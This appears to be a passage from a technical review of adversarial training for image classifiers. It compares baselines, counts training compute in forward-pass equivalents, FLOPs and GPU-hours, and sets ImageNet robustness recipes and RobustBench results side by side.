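| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.62% | 78.58% | 55.27% |
| with ADR | 86.11% | 79.90% | 55.26% |
| with IKL | 85.31% | 79.91% | 57.15% |

In this comparison, ADR improves clean accuracy and robustness to small changes but not robustness at the standard bound, while IKL improves all three. Huang, Chen and Lin took some baseline figures from the original papers and measured others on released models, so the rows may differ in more than the named method. The gains also change when the training set includes synthetic data.

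### Matching the baseline to the claim

A new loss should be compared with PGD adversarial training and TRADES, using the same network, data, attack steps and number of epochs. TRADES should be run with several values of β, and each run should be represented by its best checkpoint, chosen on held-out training images. Training both the new loss and the baselines with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is also useful. If the advantage disappears, the new loss was mostly limiting robust overfitting.

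A training method meant to save compute should be compared with two baselines. The first is full-length PGD training, which shows how much accuracy the new method loses. The second is PGD training shortened to use the same compute as the new method. For example, single-step training for 90 epochs makes 180 forward and backward passes per training image, and PGD training with two attack steps makes the same number in 60 epochs. If the shortened run is equally robust, the new method hasn't saved anything. Among published methods that save compute, ATAS is a stronger baseline than free training. On ImageNet, the comparison should use a perturbation size of 4/255 and a network at least as large as a ResNet-50, because an unstable method can look stable in easier settings.

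When evaluating a new architecture, the choice between PGD training and TRADES matters less than using the same method, ε, data and starting point (random or pretrained weights) for every network. Each network should still have its own learning rate and best checkpoint, since networks may peak at different epochs. Single-step training is a bad choice because whether it collapses depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD gave the WideResNet-28-10 51.27% robust accuracy and the ResNet-18 45.97%. Single-step training reversed the ranking, with scores of 0.00% and 42.95%.

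## Counting what a training run costs

Single-step training makes two forward-backward passes per image, and ten-step PGD training makes eleven. Passes are easy to count, but they don't all take the same amount of compute. Comparisons are more accurate in forward-pass equivalents, where one equivalent is the compute needed to evaluate the network once on one image.

### One training step

An ordinary training step takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. One of these is the forward pass itself, and the backward pass accounts for the other two. The backward pass computes two gradients at each layer: one for the layer's weights, which the optimiser uses to update them, and one for the layer's input, which is passed back to the layer before it. Across the whole network, computing each kind of gradient takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

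An attack step costs only 2. The attacker changes pixels and leaves the weights alone, so the backward pass can skip the weight gradients.

Bartoldson and colleagues used these figures to cost a training step of TRADES, whose loss compares predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image. With ten PGD steps, the cost is:

| Part of the step | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|
| Clean predictions for the attack | 1 |
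| Ten attack steps | 20 |
| Forward passes on the clean and attacked images for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

This takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step. The clean image goes through the network twice, so reusing the first result could bring the total down to 26.

The same arithmetic works for any number of attack steps $K$. PGD adversarial training needs no clean predictions, and its loss uses only the attacked image:

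$$C_{\text{TRADES}}=2K+1+2+4=2K+7,\qquad C_{\text{PGD}}=2K+1+2=2K+3$$

The table gives the compute per training image, with the multiple of ordinary training in brackets. Both formulas extend the published count by arithmetic, not measurement.

| Method | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 5 (1.7×) | 7 (2.3×) | 9 (3.0×) | 23 (7.7×) |
| TRADES | 9 (3.0×) | 11 (3.7×) | 13 (4.3×) | 27 (9.0×) |
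| Free training, K replays | 3 (1.0×) | 6 (2.0×) | 9 (3.0×) | 30 (10.0×) |

Each replay in free training takes 3 units of compute, the same as an ordinary step, because the weights and the perturbation share one backward pass, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) notes. If the number of epochs is reduced in proportion to the number of replays, the total should equal that of ordinary training. The running times in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) fit this well. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 811 minutes, and free training with two to ten replays took between 767 and 816 minutes.

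The extra pass in adversarial weight perturbation adds about 3 to the count with PGD training and about 6 with TRADES. With three attack steps, this raises the TRADES count from 13 to 19, an increase of almost half.

### Other ways of counting

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) counts every backward pass as 2, including those in the attack, so an attack step counts as 3 and ten-step TRADES as 37 instead of 27. The paper also estimates that TRADES takes 1.3 times as much compute as PGD training with one attack step and 1.08 times as much with ten, while the formulas above give 1.8 and 1.17. The main reason for the difference is probably that the paper describes TRADES as needing just one extra forward pass, which leaves out the larger backward pass.

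The right rule for counting the attack's compute depends on the code. In PyTorch, requesting only the gradient with respect to the image skips the weight gradients. Calling the general backward function computes them too, unless the programmer has frozen the weights. When the weight gradients are computed, each attack step takes as much compute as three forward passes.

*Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) counts only backward passes, which gives 20 million for a single-step run and 80 million for seven-step PGD. Free training with eight replays also comes to 80 million. However, if the PGD attack skips the weight gradients, the PGD run takes the equivalent of 17 forward passes per image and the free run takes 24, so the free run uses about 40% more compute.

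The same correction applies to the shortened baseline in the previous section, which matched 90 epochs of single-step training with 60 epochs of two-step PGD. Those runs use 450 and 420 units of compute per training image, so 64 epochs of two-step PGD would be a closer match.

Some methods attack only part of each batch. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) attacks a share $p$ of the images with $K$ steps and reuses the attack's gradients to update the weights, so a pass through the data takes $pK+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one. Dividing the number of epochs by that factor keeps total computation equal to that of ordinary training. With one attack step on a fifth of the images, 120 epochs would become 100.

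### An ImageNet run in GPU-hours and FLOPs

Huang, Chen and Lin trained their ImageNet classifiers for 100 epochs using TRADES with three attack steps. Each epoch took about 20 minutes on four H100 graphics cards:

$$100\times 20\ \text{min}=2{,}000\ \text{min}\approx 33.3\ \text{hours},\qquad 33.3\ \text{hours}\times 4\ \text{cards}\approx 133\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

The 20 minutes is a rounded figure for all their ImageNet runs. Half the settings in their main comparison add a loss that makes training about 13% longer, so one run could easily take 10% or 15% more or less than 133 GPU-hours.

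An estimate of the arithmetic gives a rough check. FLOPs here means the total number of floating-point operations, not the number per second. For the ViT-B/16 network, the estimate uses these assumptions:

- One forward pass takes about 35 billion FLOPs. The network cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches and adds one extra token. Each of the 197 goes through about 85 million weights, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes 33.5 billion. Attention between patches adds about 1.5 billion.
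- Each training image costs 13 forward-pass equivalents.
- An epoch contains 1.28 million images, whether or not some of them are synthetic.
- Data loading, validation and the optimiser take no time.

The whole run then takes

$$35\times10^{9}\times 13\times 1.28\times10^{6}\times 100\approx 5.8\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

This is about 120 trillion FLOPs per second on each card over 133 GPU-hours. The fastest version of the H100 has a nominal peak of about 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and half that in TF32, a slower and more precise format. The run would have used 12% of the 16-bit peak or 25% of the TF32 peak, which is not very efficient but is believable for research code.

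The assumption about the epoch matters most, because Huang, Chen and Lin also generated 4 million synthetic images. They mainly follow the setup of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which keeps the epoch the same size however many images are generated. On CIFAR-10, an epoch always has 50,000 images, for example 15,000 real and 35,000 synthetic. If an ImageNet epoch instead went through all 5.28 million real and synthetic images, each card would have needed to sustain about 500 trillion FLOPs per second. That is more than half the 16-bit peak and slightly above the TF32 peak, so the smaller epoch is much more likely.

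### How each unit can mislead

The next table compares this run with two of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. The CIFAR-10 totals use Debenedetti and colleagues' measurements of 10.5 billion FLOPs per forward pass for the smaller network and 77.6 billion for the larger.

| Run | Epochs | Images seen | Cost per image | Total FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 2,400 | 120 million | 27 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ |
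| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 100 million | 27 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 100 | 128 million | 13 | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Epochs are the least useful unit here. The ImageNet run has a twentieth as many epochs as the WideResNet-70-16 run but processes more images. Epoch counts also leave out replays. *SORA* (2026) includes a free-training baseline with ten epochs and eight replays, which takes as much compute as 80 ordinary epochs. Anyone who reports epochs should also report how many images each epoch contains and how many times the network trains on each image.

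The number of images seen accounts for the size of the dataset but not for the network or the attack. It was between 100 and 128 million in all three runs, while their total FLOPs differ by a factor of six.

FLOPs include both factors and don't depend on the hardware, which makes them the best single unit for comparing methods. They still need a stated convention, because many tools count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which halves the total. The two main CIFAR-10 studies use the same convention. Bartoldson and colleagues' rule for total compute, FLOPs ≈ 7822ND, implies 77 billion FLOPs for a forward pass of WideResNet-70-16, within 1% of the figure from Debenedetti and colleagues.

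A bigger weakness of FLOPs is that they can be a poor guide to training time. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), an ordinary epoch of a ResNet-50 took 19.25 seconds, and an epoch with 20 PGD steps took 123.85 seconds, 6.4 times as long. The formula gives 43 forward-pass equivalents with the attack and 3 without it, a ratio of 14.3. Ordinary epochs probably spend much of their time on work that the attack doesn't repeat, such as loading images.

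The ratio also changes between datasets. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives total training times for the same network, a PreActResNet-18:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | PGD training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.25 min | 18.73 min | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.07 min | 36.63 min | 4.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.68 min | 230.21 min | 3.6 |

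If the number of attack steps was the same throughout, counting passes would give the same ratio for all three. A slowdown measured on CIFAR-10 is therefore a bad basis for planning an ImageNet run.

It is safer to time a few epochs on the actual machine. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) models the time per epoch as a fixed part plus an amount for each attack step:

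$$T(K)=a+bK$$

Timing one epoch at $K=1$ and another at $K=3$ gives $a$ and $b$, which can then be used to estimate the time for any other number of steps. The paper's values come from MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, so only the procedure carries over to ImageNet.

GPU-hours include the overheads that FLOPs miss, but one card may do several times as much work in an hour as another. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), a study of language models, uses FLOPs for its main comparison because the cluster's scheduler assigned runs to H200, L40S or RTX A6000 cards. Differences in GPU-hours would partly have reflected which card each run was assigned.

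A run that takes more GPU-hours than another can still need fewer FLOPs. Huang, Chen and Lin report about two minutes per CIFAR epoch on four H100s. If that rounded figure holds for WideResNet-28-10, a 2,400-epoch CIFAR run takes 320 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the ImageNet run, but needs about 40% fewer FLOPs.

Wall-clock time depends on the number of cards as well as their type. The 133 GPU-hour run takes 33 hours on four cards and would take at least 133 hours on one. Readers therefore need the number and model of the cards to work out the training budget from wall-clock time.

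Debenedetti and colleagues also convert training into electricity and carbon. They sample the power the cards draw, multiply it by the training time, and add 58% for cooling and other overheads. They then assume $0.12 and 566 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour. If the H100s in the ImageNet run drew their maximum of about 700 watts throughout, the run would use about 147 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $18 and emit 83 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent. Both figures depend heavily on location, and $18 is far below the price of renting the cards.

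### Costs usually left out

The 133 GPU-hours cover only the final training run. Huang, Chen and Lin started from DINOv3 weights, which other researchers had already trained on a very large collection of images, almost certainly using far more than 133 GPU-hours. This earlier training affects a comparison if one method starts from random weights, but not if every method starts from the same weights.

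Using synthetic data requires training a generator and sampling from it. Debenedetti and colleagues leave both out of their totals because pretrained generators are freely available, many runs can share the same images, and generating them takes negligible compute compared with training. That last point depends on how many images the method needs. Wang and colleagues generated 5 million CIFAR-10 images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier scored highest within their classes. At about 20 sampling steps per image, this takes at least 100 million evaluations of the generator. Training on the result for 400 epochs takes 540 million forward-pass equivalents. For their largest run, generating 50 million images takes at least a billion evaluations, and training takes 2.7 billion forward-pass equivalents.

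These counts suggest that sampling can be a substantial share of the total for someone who generates the images and trains only one model. They don't give an exact ratio, because the generator and the classifier are different networks.

Hyperparameter search also uses compute, which the reported total rarely includes. Bartoldson and colleagues trained preliminary models to choose the batch size and learning rate for each dataset size. The best learning rate fell from 0.3 for up to 10 million images to 0.1 for 300 million, so they couldn't have reused one setting for every size. Huang, Chen and Lin saved compute by using CIFAR-100 to choose the strength of their additional loss and reusing that value on the other datasets. If researchers tune a new method but copy the baseline's settings from an older paper, the two have different training budgets even when their final runs use the same amount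 of compute.

Failed runs also use compute. Huang, Chen and Lin tried replacing the diffusion features in their method with features from three other pretrained models. Every run collapsed within a few epochs, and lowering the strength of the loss didn't help. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute too. Wang and colleagues could not repeat every experiment, so they trained one CIFAR-10 configuration five times to estimate the variation.

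A whole project can take many times the compute of a single training run. Huang, Chen and Lin estimate that all their experiments took 6,000 GPU-hours, about 45 times as many as one ImageNet run. The eight settings in their main ImageNet comparison, with three runs each, would account for about 3,200 of those hours. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²² FLOPs on 238 runs, while their best model took over 10²¹. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models in more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

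Evaluation takes little compute compared with a long training run. Each AutoAttack pass counts as about one forward-pass equivalent, because the attacks never need weight gradients. Testing a strong ImageNet model takes 27 million passes, or 1.6% of the 1.7 billion forward-pass equivalents in the ViT-B/16 run. Validation during training can take a larger share. Running 40-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after every CIFAR-10 epoch adds about 6% to the compute for ten-step TRADES.

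For fast training on small datasets, evaluation can take more compute than training. A 30-epoch single-step run on CIFAR-10 takes the equivalent of 7.5 million forward passes. If the model reaches 43% robust accuracy, AutoAttack needs roughly 43 million passes to evaluate it on all 10,000 test images, almost six times as many as training.

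## ImageNet training recipes and their results

Two research groups trained a standard ViT-B on ImageNet with PGD adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, one network scored 28.8% and the other 53.5%. Both groups used the same kind of loss, so the 25-point gap comes from the rest of the training recipe, namely the initial weights, the augmentation, the number of epochs and the number of attack steps. Network design and input resolution also affect ImageNet scores, and two papers that report a new method often differ in several of these choices at once.

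### Early recipes for vision transformers

Vision transformers use attention layers to pass information between image patches. In ordinary training, they rely on heavy augmentation, which makes strong random changes to the training images. MixUp blends two images, CutMix pastes part of one image onto another, RandAugment distorts colours and shapes, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that this recipe works badly in adversarial training. With it, the small transformer XCiT-S12 reached a robust accuracy of 28.70%, compared with 35.51% for a ResNet-50 of about the same size. In ordinary training, the transformer is six points more accurate than the ResNet-50.

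To find out why, they trained 32 models on a random subset of 100 ImageNet classes, covering all sixteen combinations of the four augmentations, and tested them with the first attack in AutoAttack. Using none of the four gave 3.84 points more robust accuracy than using all four, with no loss of clean accuracy. The final recipe keeps only flips, crops and mild colour changes. It also raises ε gradually at the start of training and uses a larger weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

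On all 1,000 classes, the new recipe raised XCiT-S12 to 41.78%, a gain of 13.1 points. The larger XCiT-L12 reached 47.60%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is already hard and that heavy augmentation makes it too hard. They also found that few-step attacks stayed more effective throughout training under the light recipe, so the network learned from stronger adversarial images.

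Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, tested many of the same choices, mostly on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their main findings at 8/255 were:

- Starting from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet images raised ViT-B's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly 16 points. From random weights, the network could not even fit the training images.
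- Without gradient clipping, which shrinks any weight gradient that is too large, ViT-B stayed at 10%, the level of guessing.
- MixUp and CutMix helped, while RandAugment hurt.
- Training for 80 epochs was no better than training for 40.

They also proposed two ways to weaken the attack early in training. One blocks the attack's gradient through randomly chosen attention layers, and the other removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. Both effects fade to zero over the first 5 to 20 epochs.

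In 10-epoch ImageNet runs with five attack steps, these changes raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.81% to 34.62%. Swin-B, a transformer that processes the image at several scales, gained much less, from 37.91% to 38.61%. The changes probably helped ViT-B more by fixing a poor short run than by improving the model that full training would produce, and nobody has shown a 6-point gain on a fully trained ImageNet ViT-B. On CIFAR-10, the same changes added only one point to a ViT-B that already trained well, but 15 points to ConViT-B, a related network whose baseline run had gone badly.

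Mo and colleagues give one good reason not to choose an ImageNet architecture on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 beat the similarly sized Swin-Ti by 49.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10 but lost by 61.0% to 71.8% on Imagenette. The comparison is confounded because the transformers followed the new recipe and the convolutional networks followed a default one. The transformers' starting weights also came from ImageNet, which contains the Imagenette classes.

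### What each choice adds

Singh and colleagues ran a better controlled experiment on full ImageNet. They made one change at a time to three networks of 22 to 29 million parameters: a ConvNeXt, a ViT and an "isotropic" ConvNeXt, which replaces the attention in a ViT-like layout with convolutions. Each network also had a version with a convolutional stem.

The baseline run started from random weights, used only random crops and lasted 50 epochs. The next run started from the weights of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They then added heavy augmentation, and finally extended training to 300 epochs. Every run used two attack steps at 4/255. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, and each column keeps the changes to its left:

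| Network | Random weights | Trained weights | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

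Starting adversarial training from the weights of an ordinary trained classifier improved every network, by 4.5 to 9.9 points. This required no extra data, because those classifiers were trained on the same ImageNet-1k images. Starting from a classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, brought no further benefit. Mo and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10. The benefit seems to come from starting with a network that already classifies well.

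Heavy augmentation added about 5 points to both ConvNeXts and almost nothing to the other four networks. This seems to contradict Debenedetti and colleagues, who got better results without it. The starting weights probably explain the difference. Training failed when Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random weights, but it can apparently combine augmented images and attacks if the network already classifies well.

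**Schedule length.** Training for six times as many epochs added 2.0 to 5.7 points, with the largest gains for the isotropic ConvNeXt and ViT. Mo and colleagues' finding on small datasets that longer training doesn't help therefore does not hold on ImageNet. But the experiment has no 300-epoch run with light augmentation, so it is unclear whether the ViT gains came from the longer schedule alone or from augmentation that only helps in long runs.

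**Stem.** The stem is a network's first few layers. In a ViT, the convolutional version replaces the usual cut into 16×16 patches with four overlapping convolutions, each of which halves the resolution. ConvNeXt uses 4×4 patches, so it needs only two. When training started from random weights, the new stem added 0.5 points to ConvNeXt-T and 2.6 to ViT-S, with almost no change in size. The gains in other norms, covered earlier, were much larger. The comparison in the later columns is slightly unfair because no pretrained weights existed for the new stems, so Singh and colleagues first gave those networks another 100 epochs of ordinary training.

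The results in the table come from one run per setting. In Huang, Chen and Lin's ImageNet experiments, the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.02 and 0.44 points for adversarially trained networks without their additional loss, so a difference of half a point in the table could be chance, but a difference of four or five points almost certainly isn't. Varying weight decay and label smoothing around their defaults made no difference in Singh and colleagues' experiments, and averaging the weights had little or no effect on robustness.

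### Larger networks and longer schedules

Network size matters more than schedule length in these results. With a convolutional stem, heavy augmentation and 50 epochs, robust accuracy rose with size in both families:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 47.5% (29M parameters) | 52.4% (50M) | 54.4% (89M) |
| ViT | 44.0% (23M) | 48.8% (40M) | 52.6% (87M) |

The small ConvNeXt reached 49.5% after 300 epochs. The medium one beat it by 3 points after 50 epochs, with about a third of the adversarial training compute. Someone with limited compute and enough memory should probably try a larger network before a longer schedule. The large ConvNeXt gained 1.8 points when Singh and colleagues extended its training to 250 epochs.

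It is harder to say which type of network is best. In an older comparison by Bai and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues list, a ResNet-50 scored 35.5% and a ViT-S scored 36.6%, both after 100 epochs of training with one attack step. Modern convolutional networks do much better than that ResNet, but whether they beat transformers depends on the recipe. With patch stems and 50 epochs, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B scored 54.3% and their ViT-B scored 50.0%. With Huang, Chen and Lin's recipe and only real images, ViT-B was ahead, 51.6% to 49.4%.

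### Attack steps and resolution

Most ImageNet recipes use one to three attack steps during training, far fewer than the ten that are common on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues varied the number for ConvNeXts with a convolutional stem:

| Network and schedule | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs | 46.4% | 47.5% | |
| ConvNeXt-T, 300 epochs | | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, 250 epochs | | 56.1% | 56.3% |

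Training with two attack steps instead of one takes about 40% more compute per image and raises robust accuracy by 1.1 points. A third step takes about 29% more compute than two and adds at most 0.7 points. It also lowered the larger network's clean accuracy from 75.9% to 75.2%. Two steps look like a reasonable default. The one-step ConvNeXt shows no sign of the catastrophic overfitting seen in the single-step ResNet-50 at the same bound, but the two networks were trained with different starting weights, augmentation and attacks.

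Resolution can raise a score without any further training. An ImageNet model resizes each picture before classifying it, so a tester can feed it larger images than it saw in training. Singh and colleagues did this with a ConvNeXt-B trained at 224×224:

| ε | 192 px | 224 px | 256 px | 288 px | 320 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
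| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

Larger images give the network more detail, which raises clean accuracy, but they also give the attacker more pixel values to change. A 256×256 image has 31% more of them than a 224×224 image, and each can still change by the full ε. At ε = 4/255, the benefit of extra detail outweighs the attacker's advantage up to 320 pixels. At ε = 8/255, the attacker benefits more, and robust accuracy above 256 pixels is lower than at the training resolution.

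Across eight networks, using the best test resolution added between 0.2 and 2.2 points at 4/255. Many papers claim gains of this size for a new training method, so a comparison should test every model at the same resolution or search for the best resolution for each.

In the same experiments, Singh and colleagues trained for a larger bound by taking models trained at 4/255 and continuing for 25 epochs at 8/255. The ConvNeXt-B already had 30.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 before the extra training, which raised it to 33.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. An XCiT-L that Debenedetti and colleagues trained at 8/255 from the start for 110 epochs reached 28.7%. The ConvNeXt-B's 25 epochs came after a long run at 4/255, so its total compute isn't lower.

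### The ARES models

Liu, Dong and colleagues introduced ARES-Bench in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). The benchmark tests image classifiers against both adversarial attacks and natural changes in the data. They objected that existing benchmarks were going out of date and mostly compared models at a single point, such as one value of ε.

The models released with the benchmark have mattered more for ImageNet training than the benchmark itself. Reznik and colleagues describe the recipe for the ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin models as 300 epochs with three attack steps, strong augmentation, the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve. The ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and used plain stochastic gradient descent.

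Singh and colleagues tested two of the medium-sized ARES models. ConvNeXt-B scored 55.8% and Swin-B scored 56.2%, almost the same as Singh and colleagues' own ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained for 250 epochs with two attack steps. The ARES runs used about 50% more compute.

Swin-B's robust accuracy can vary by more than 17 points with the training recipe, so a quoted figure is hard to interpret without knowing the recipe. The network scored 38.6% after Mo and colleagues trained it for 10 epochs, 48.1% after another group trained it for 90 epochs with three attack steps, and 56.2% with the ARES recipe.

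### Web-scale adversarial training

The highest ImageNet score among these recipes comes from a much larger training run, described in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its method, AdvXL, is meant to train very large networks on web data with a manageable amount of compute. It does most of its adversarial training on tiny images and then switches to full-sized ones.

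The training data combine ImageNet-1k with DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned images from the web. The largest network is ViT-g/14, which cuts images into patches of 14×14 pixels. Because a transformer's compute grows roughly in line with the number of patches, the published schedule shows where the savings come from:

| Images seen | Resolution | Patches per image | Share of all patches |
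|---|---|---|---|
| 5.12 billion | 84×84 | 36 | 93% |
| 38.4 million | 224×224 | 256 | 5% |
| 6.4 million | 336×336 | 576 | 2% |

An 84×84 image has about a seventh as many patches as a 224×224 one, so the first stage takes about a seventh of the compute it would take at full size. It is still very large, processing as many images as 4,000 passes through ImageNet-1k, compared with 30 and 5 passes for the later stages.

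The same numbers give a rough estimate of the training compute, assuming that ViT-g has its usual one billion weights and that training used plain PGD with two attack steps at low resolution and three afterwards. The AdvXL code repository lists the number of steps as "2/3", which fits those step counts. The whole run then needs about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, nearly 50 times as many as the ViT-B/16 run estimated in the previous section. At the efficiency of that run, it would take around 6,500 hours on one H100. The estimate ignores attention between patches and any processing of the captions, so the true figure is probably higher.

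The model reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues report an improvement of 11.4 points over the previous ℓ∞ record. They also report gains of 14.2 points against ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 against ℓ1 attacks, so the ℓ∞ improvement didn't make the model less robust in the other two norms.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the web images, because AdvXL also used a far larger network, a much longer schedule and a higher final resolution. ViT-H/14, a smaller network trained with the same data and schedule, scored 69.8%, only 1.2 points less, with identical clean accuracy. Network size within this range therefore explains little of the lead. Separating the effect of the web data from that of the longer schedule would require another run with 5 billion samples drawn from ImageNet alone.

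### Starting weights in 2026

Few research groups can repeat AdvXL, but it takes less compute to benefit from web-scale data by starting from weights that someone else has trained on it without attacks. In 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin started their 100-epoch TRADES runs (see the previous section for their compute) from DINOv3 weights, which were trained without labels.

They report 48.06% robust accuracy for a ViT-B/16 trained from random weights and 54.88% for one that started from DINOv3. The 6.8-point difference may not be entirely due to the starting weights. The 54.88% run also trained on 4 million generated images, and the paper doesn't specify which images the run from random weights used. There are two possibilities:

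- If both runs used the generated images, the starting weights account for all 6.8 points.
- If the run from random weights used only real images, the right comparison is with the DINOv3 run on real images, which scored 51.62%. The starting weights then account for 3.6 points and the generated images for the other 3.3.

The number of epochs for the run from random weights isn't specified either. Such a run usually needs more epochs, so 48.06% may understate what the network could reach. The safest estimate of the benefit of DINOv3 weights here is 3.6 to 6.8 points. Even the upper figure is within the range of gains that Singh and colleagues got from ordinary ImageNet-1k weights, although their networks were smaller.

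The DINOv3 recipe also may not be a strong baseline. On real images, it gave ConvNeXt-B 71.9% clean accuracy and 49.4% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, which started from ImageNet-1k weights, reached 75.6% and 54.3% after 50 epochs with two attack steps, using roughly a quarter of the compute for adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin matched that robust accuracy only with the 4 million generated images, and their clean accuracy was still about a point lower.

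The two recipes also use different losses and optimisers, so the DINOv3 weights aren't necessarily the problem. Nobody has yet compared DINOv3 and ImageNet-1k weights using the same recipe. Whatever the cause, the gap is large enough that any improvement measured on the weaker baseline should be checked on the stronger one.

The same paper introduces an additional loss, called diffusion representation alignment, that pulls the classifier's features for an attacked image towards those a frozen diffusion model computes for the same image. With generated images in the training set, it raised ConvNeXt-B from 54.3% to 56.4% and ViT-B from 54.9% to 55.5%. It added 2.2 points to the ViT-B trained from random weights. The best of these scores roughly matches those of the ARES and Singh models from 2023, which trained for 250 or 300 epochs.

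### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench doesn't include the highest published ImageNet score. The highest score in its software package's tables is 59.68%, more than 11 points below AdvXL's. The tables rank only models that people have submitted, so a missing model may never have been submitted.

Four of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues took from the leaderboard in February 2025 were ARES models, and three more were built on ARES weights. The two largest ARES models, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, have just under 200 million parameters each. On a sample of 1,000 images, their robust accuracies were 60.1% and 62.3%, and their clean accuracies were 78.8% and 79.7%. The sampling uncertainty is about ±3 points, so these figures don't show that either model beats the 59.68% entry, which RobustBench tested on 5,000 images.

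Bunzel's 2026 survey covers the whole leaderboard. Its 30 ImageNet models average 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy, and the ten most robust average 77.9% clean accuracy. The survey's figure captions give about 64% as the highest robust accuracy on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but its text lists a CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%, so the ImageNet maximum isn't reliable either. The survey also lists Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B at about 81.5% clean accuracy, while their paper reports 75.9%. The current record is best taken from the live leaderboard and cited with the date.

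### Results side by side

The next table lists results at 4/255 under AutoAttack. "Epochs" counts only adversarial training. A dash means the sources used here give no value, and "none" means training started from random weights. Parameter counts for standard networks don't depend on who trained them.

| Network | Recipe | Parameters | Pretraining data | Epochs | Attack steps | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
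| ViT-B | Mo and colleagues | 87M | ImageNet-1k | 10 | 5 | — | 34.6% |
| Swin-B | Mo and colleagues | 88M | ImageNet-1k | 10 | 5 | 74.4% | 38.6% |
| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 104M | none | 110 | 1 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ViT-B | Huang, Chen and Lin | 87M | none | — | — | 70.7% | 48.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Huang, Chen and Lin, real images | 89M | DINOv3 | 100 | 3 | 71.9% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | 87M | ImageNet-1k | 50 | 2 | 73.3% | 50.0% |
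| ViT-B | Huang, Chen and Lin, real images | 87M | DINOv3 | 100 | 3 | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Singh and colleagues | 89M | ImageNet-1k | 50 | 2 | 75.6% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Huang, Chen and Lin, with generated images | 89M | DINOv3 | 100 | 3 | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| ViT-B | Huang, Chen and Lin, with generated images | 87M | DINOv3 | 100 | 3 | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ARES | 89M | — | 300 | 3 | 76.0% | 55.8% |
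| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 89M | ImageNet-1k | 250 | 2 | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| Swin-B | ARES | 88M | — | 300 | 3 | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Huang, Chen and Lin, with generated images and alignment loss | 89M | DINOv3 | 100 | 3 | 76.3% | 56.4% |
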